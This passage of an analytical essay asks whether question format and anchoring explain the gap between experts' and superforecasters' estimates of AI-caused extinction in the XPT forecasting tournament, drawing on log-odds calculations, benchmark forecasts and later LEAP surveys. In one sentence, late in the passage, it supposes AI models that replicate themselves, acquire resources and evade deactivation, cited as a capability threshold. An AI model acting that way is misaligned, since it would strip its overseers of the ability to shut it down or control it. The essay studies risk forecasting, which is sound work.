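All the answers are percentages and each row asks about a different event, so the near-agreement in the bottom row isn't a format effect. Both the outcome and the period change between the top and bottom rows, but the rows in between help to separate their effects. Widening the outcome while keeping the deadline at 2100 cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6, and extending the period then cuts it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the wider outcome accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the ratio. In percentage points, however, the wider outcome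 increases the gap from 20 points to 27, and only the longer period narrows it. Karger's view that the two camps disagree mainly about timing therefore fits the percentage points much better than the ratios.

The concerned participants put most of the risk of a bad outcome before 2100, while the sceptics put most of it later. The concerned participants gave a 3% chance that one of the bad outcomes would happen between 2100 and 2200, and 1% for the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 12% and 20% for the same periods.

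The two groups also worry about different things. For extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% for AI killing everyone intentionally and 3% for AI doing so by accident, while the sceptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.01%. The difference was much smaller for people using AI to cause extinction, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics were more pessimistic about people misusing AI in ways that badly damaged wellbeing, at 4% compared with 2%. Much of the sceptics' 30% may therefore come from futures in which humanity survives but life is miserable. The organisers didn't ask for the probability of existential catastrophe over the full thousand years, so we don't know how far a longer deadline alone would have closed the gap.

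## How much of the gap question format could explain

Experts and superforecasters in the XPT answered the same question on the same scale, so the format could have created the gap only if it shifted one group's answers more than the other's. If it inflated everyone's answers by the same factor, both medians would be wrong but the gap would be real.

In log-odds, this is a simple sum:

observed gap = difference in belief + (shift in experts' answers − shift in superforecasters' answers).

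The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% differ by 0.91 in base-10 log odds. If both groups believed the same thing, the question format must have raised the experts' answers by 0.91 more than the superforecasters'. The general public's median fell by 5.8 when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the scale and added reference events, so format could explain the whole gap if its effects on the two groups differed by about a sixth of that fall.

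If the question format instead moved both groups by the full 5.8 orders of magnitude, the experts' median belief would be about 1 in 20 million and the superforecasters' about 1 in 160 million. Both published figures would then be useless as estimates of the risk, but the groups would still disagree eightfold. The true gap could also be wider than eightfold if the superforecasters, who knew less about AI, relied more on cues in the question and so inflated their answers more than the experts did.

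### A pull towards 10%

An invented example shows how two groups with identical beliefs could produce the XPT's medians. Suppose everyone believes the probability is 1 in 10,000, but a well-known estimate of 10% pulls their answers upwards. Each answer is then a weighted average in log-odds,

L(answer) = (1 − w) × L(belief) + w × L(10%),

where L stands for log-odds and w is the weight on the anchor. The belief has log-odds of −4.00 and the anchor −0.95. A weight of 0.82 gives −1.51, which is the experts' 3%, and a weight of 0.52 gives −2.42, which is the superforecasters' 0.38%.

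This shows only what is possible. Other shared beliefs fit the two medians just as well, with different weights.

| Belief shared by both groups | Experts' weight on 10% | Superforecasters' weight on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.89 | 0.71 |

In every row, the experts take most of their answer from somebody else's number, which is a strong assumption to make about specialists. But the size of the weights depends on how people combine a belief with an anchor, which nobody knows. If they average percentages instead of log-odds, a shared belief of 1 in 10,000 requires weights of only 0.30 and 0.04.

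The XPT's background material on AI risk showed participants seven earlier forecasts. Four were 5%, and one was "1 in 10", the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from AI. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that many others didn't want to go above Ord's figure because they saw it as the most pessimistic respectable estimate. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris exchanges in which an expert would cite Ord's book as the basis for a forecast and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. If such exchanges were typical, published estimates influenced the experts more than the superforecasters.

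However, an expert who thinks the risk is about 10% because they trust Ord really believes it. That belief may be poorly founded, but their answer isn't an elicitation artifact. An answer near 10% is an artifact only if the person wrote it because they had just read that number, and would otherwise have written something quite different. The participant who estimated 22% also described the opposite effect, in which people who privately thought the risk was above 10% would have lowered their answers.

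### The same ratio on nuclear war

If superforecasters are simply more comfortable with small probabilities, they should give lower answers than experts on every subject. They have had more practice, and the rounding analysis of their earlier forecasts showed that they make finer distinctions than other people, at least between probabilities of a few per cent.

The median probability of extinction by nuclear war was 0.55% among domain experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. The ratio of these medians, 7.4, is close to the 7.9 for AI, so both groups considered extinction by nuclear war just under a fifth as likely as extinction by AI. When the question format changed for the public, their estimates fell 600,000-fold, but AI's share of the total risk hardly moved. Experts and superforecasters likewise agree on the relative size of the dangers but not on the level, so the gap between them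 looks rather like one produced by a change in format.

It would be easy to make too much of this.

The experts' median estimate for nuclear war comes from only about a dozen nuclear specialists, and people who choose to work on a danger may worry about it more than others do. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that joining a months-long forecasting tournament was a much stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That would raise their estimates of every risk, whatever answer scale the question used.

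The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates also varies more than a general habit of using the scale would predict. Such a habit should depend on the size of the number, not on the subject. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives the XPT's medians for a naturally occurring disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.5%, and domain experts put it at 1%. The superforecasters' figure is close to their 0.38% for extinction by AI, but the experts' median was only twice as high here, compared with eight times as high for AI. For extinction by engineered disease, Clancy infers from the tournament's answers that the experts' estimate of the annual risk was 140 times the superforecasters'.

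Applying the invented example's anchor and weights to other questions gives mixed results. For nuclear war, a belief that led superforecasters to answer 0.074% would lead experts to answer 1.6%, three times their actual median. For extinction by AI by 2050, the experts' answer would be 1.2%, close to their actual median of 1.1%. But the example cannot account for their median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, because a pull towards 10% cannot raise an answer above 10%.

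If the twofold ratio on natural disease came entirely from habits in using the answer scale, and the same habits applied to AI, they would account for a third of the AI gap in log-odds. By the same calculation, the nuclear ratio would account for nearly all of it. Neither estimate is very reliable. Both groups had data on past pandemics, which leaves less room for real disagreement and for anchoring, and the nuclear ratio comes from very few experts.

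### Disagreement at ordinary probabilities

The four benchmarks on which the experts were more accurate provide better evidence that the groups really disagree about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.7 |
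| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 4.3 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 3.1 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 4.0 |

The odds implied by the groups' average probabilities differ by a factor of three, and most of these probabilities are large enough to write without a long string of zeros. The experts were also more bullish when the answer was a date, as in the Olympiad question, where participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold. A quirk of the percentage scale seems unlikely to have produced all of these differences.

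In log-odds, a threefold difference is about half the size of the extinction gap, but it doesn't necessarily explain half the gap, because someone can expect rapid progress and little danger. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 closed only about a sixth of the gap in log-odds, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, or comes from how the groups use small numbers.

The groups also gave different reasons for their forecasts. One participating superforecaster recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. Such reasons explain why the experts' number should be higher, but not why it should be eight times higher instead of twice, because people who agree on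 every argument can still turn "unlikely" into different figures.

At least some sceptics seem to mean something definite by small numbers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics in the later adversarial collaboration would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator had found that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. If 0.1% only meant "very unlikely", they would have had little reason to multiply it by ten. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the best short-term questions was expected to close only about one point of a roughly 20-point gap.

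Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, which fits neither explanation neatly. They attribute this to people looking for evidence that confirms what they already think, and doing so more freely when there is little risk of being embarrassed by the result. This bias would not be a format effect, because changing the question format wouldn't remove it.

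Accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions is a weak test of whether experts inflate small probabilities. Many of those questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so experts who inflate small probabilities should have scored worse, but many scoring rules barely penalise this. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

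Experts and superforecasters are much closer together in more recent forecasts of a likelier event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. So superforecasters don't give lower numbers for every kind of harm from AI. The two groups may differ on extinction because they use small probabilities differently, or because superforecasters doubt that such events could escalate to extinction.

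### Whether the effect would reach experts

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader asked whether the high estimates of extinction by AI were just a result of anchoring. A staff member said he expected the tournament's participants to be less susceptible to anchoring than the public. He also said that his team had thought a lot about framing but hadn't spent much time on anchoring, and that the size of the effect had surprised them.

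The critic agreed about the participants and expected the effect to be weakest among superforecasters, but pointed out that a millionfold effect could shrink greatly and still matter. Perhaps switching to odds would lower superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. Applied to the XPT's medians, those reductions would give about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 320,000 for experts. The gap would disappear, and the experts' estimate would be slightly lower than the superforecasters'.

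Some evidence supports the staff member's expectation. In a survey of the participants, 44% of experts said they had worked more than 200 hours in the previous year directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. The public is also a poor guide to either group. On the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

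But the experts' views weren't as settled as this suggests. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% at the first stage of the tournament to 3%. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger thinks persuasion or news about AI safety could explain the drop in the experts' median, and the many dropouts among the experts may have contributed to it. The question format stayed the same, so it can't have caused the change. Since the median halved in four months, though, a different format might have changed it too.

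An expert's settled estimate could also have been close to arbitrary when they first chose it. An expert who picked 5% years ago because it sounded suitably low, and has repeated it since, would write 5% on one form and 1 in 20 on the other, so an experiment would find no format effect.

In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticised a LEAP question that asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. The institute had presented the answers as probabilities. But someone who thinks a scenario has a 51% chance might answer 51%, or might answer 90% because they expect nearly every panellist to recognise the scenario if it happens. A member of staff defended the presentation, with a clearer qualification, and replied that the critic had confused a measurement problem in low-probability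 forecasting with framing in general. That distinction seems right, because neither a flaw in the scenario question nor good answers to it would show whether experts misuse tiny probabilities.

### The missing experiment

In September 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" form on superforecasters or domain experts, but might do so. No published study appears to have tried it since.

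To test whether answer format shifts experts' estimates as much as the public's, the experiment would randomly assign members of both groups to a percentage form or a "1 in X" form. Although the middle 90% of the XPT's non-zero answers spanned almost six units of log-odds, a dozen experts on each form would probably be enough to detect a thousandfold fall in their estimates.

Explaining the gap is harder, because researchers would have to measure how much further one group moved than the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.91, they would need about 460 people, or roughly 115 in each of the four combinations of group and form. The XPT had only about 30 AI experts. Giving everyone both forms, weeks apart and in random order, would reduce the number needed, although people who remembered their first answer might just convert it to the second form.

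### Gaps between studies

Wording matters much more when comparing estimates from different studies. The AI researchers' median of 5% in AI Impacts' survey is 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, a wider gap than the one within the XPT. But the researchers' question included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline, so at least part of the difference can be explained without scale habits or anchoring.

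The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP survey asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Only the condition differed between the two forecasts, with the same people, scale, outcome and date. The difference is 0.74 in log-odds, about four fifths of the XPT's gap between experts and superforecasters. An expert can consistently give both answers because they apply to different scenarios. But if one study had used the slow scenario and another the rapid one, a reader who saw only the two medians might have concluded that the second study had recruited experts who were far more worried.

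Wording doesn't explain every difference between studies. The XPT's AI experts gave an unconditional probability of 12% for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100. Anyone who thinks rapid progress is the most dangerous scenario should give a lower figure when not told to assume it, so the LEAP experts' unconditional median should be no higher than 10%. The choice of experts, the four years between the surveys, or chance among the XPT's 30 specialists could explain the remaining difference.
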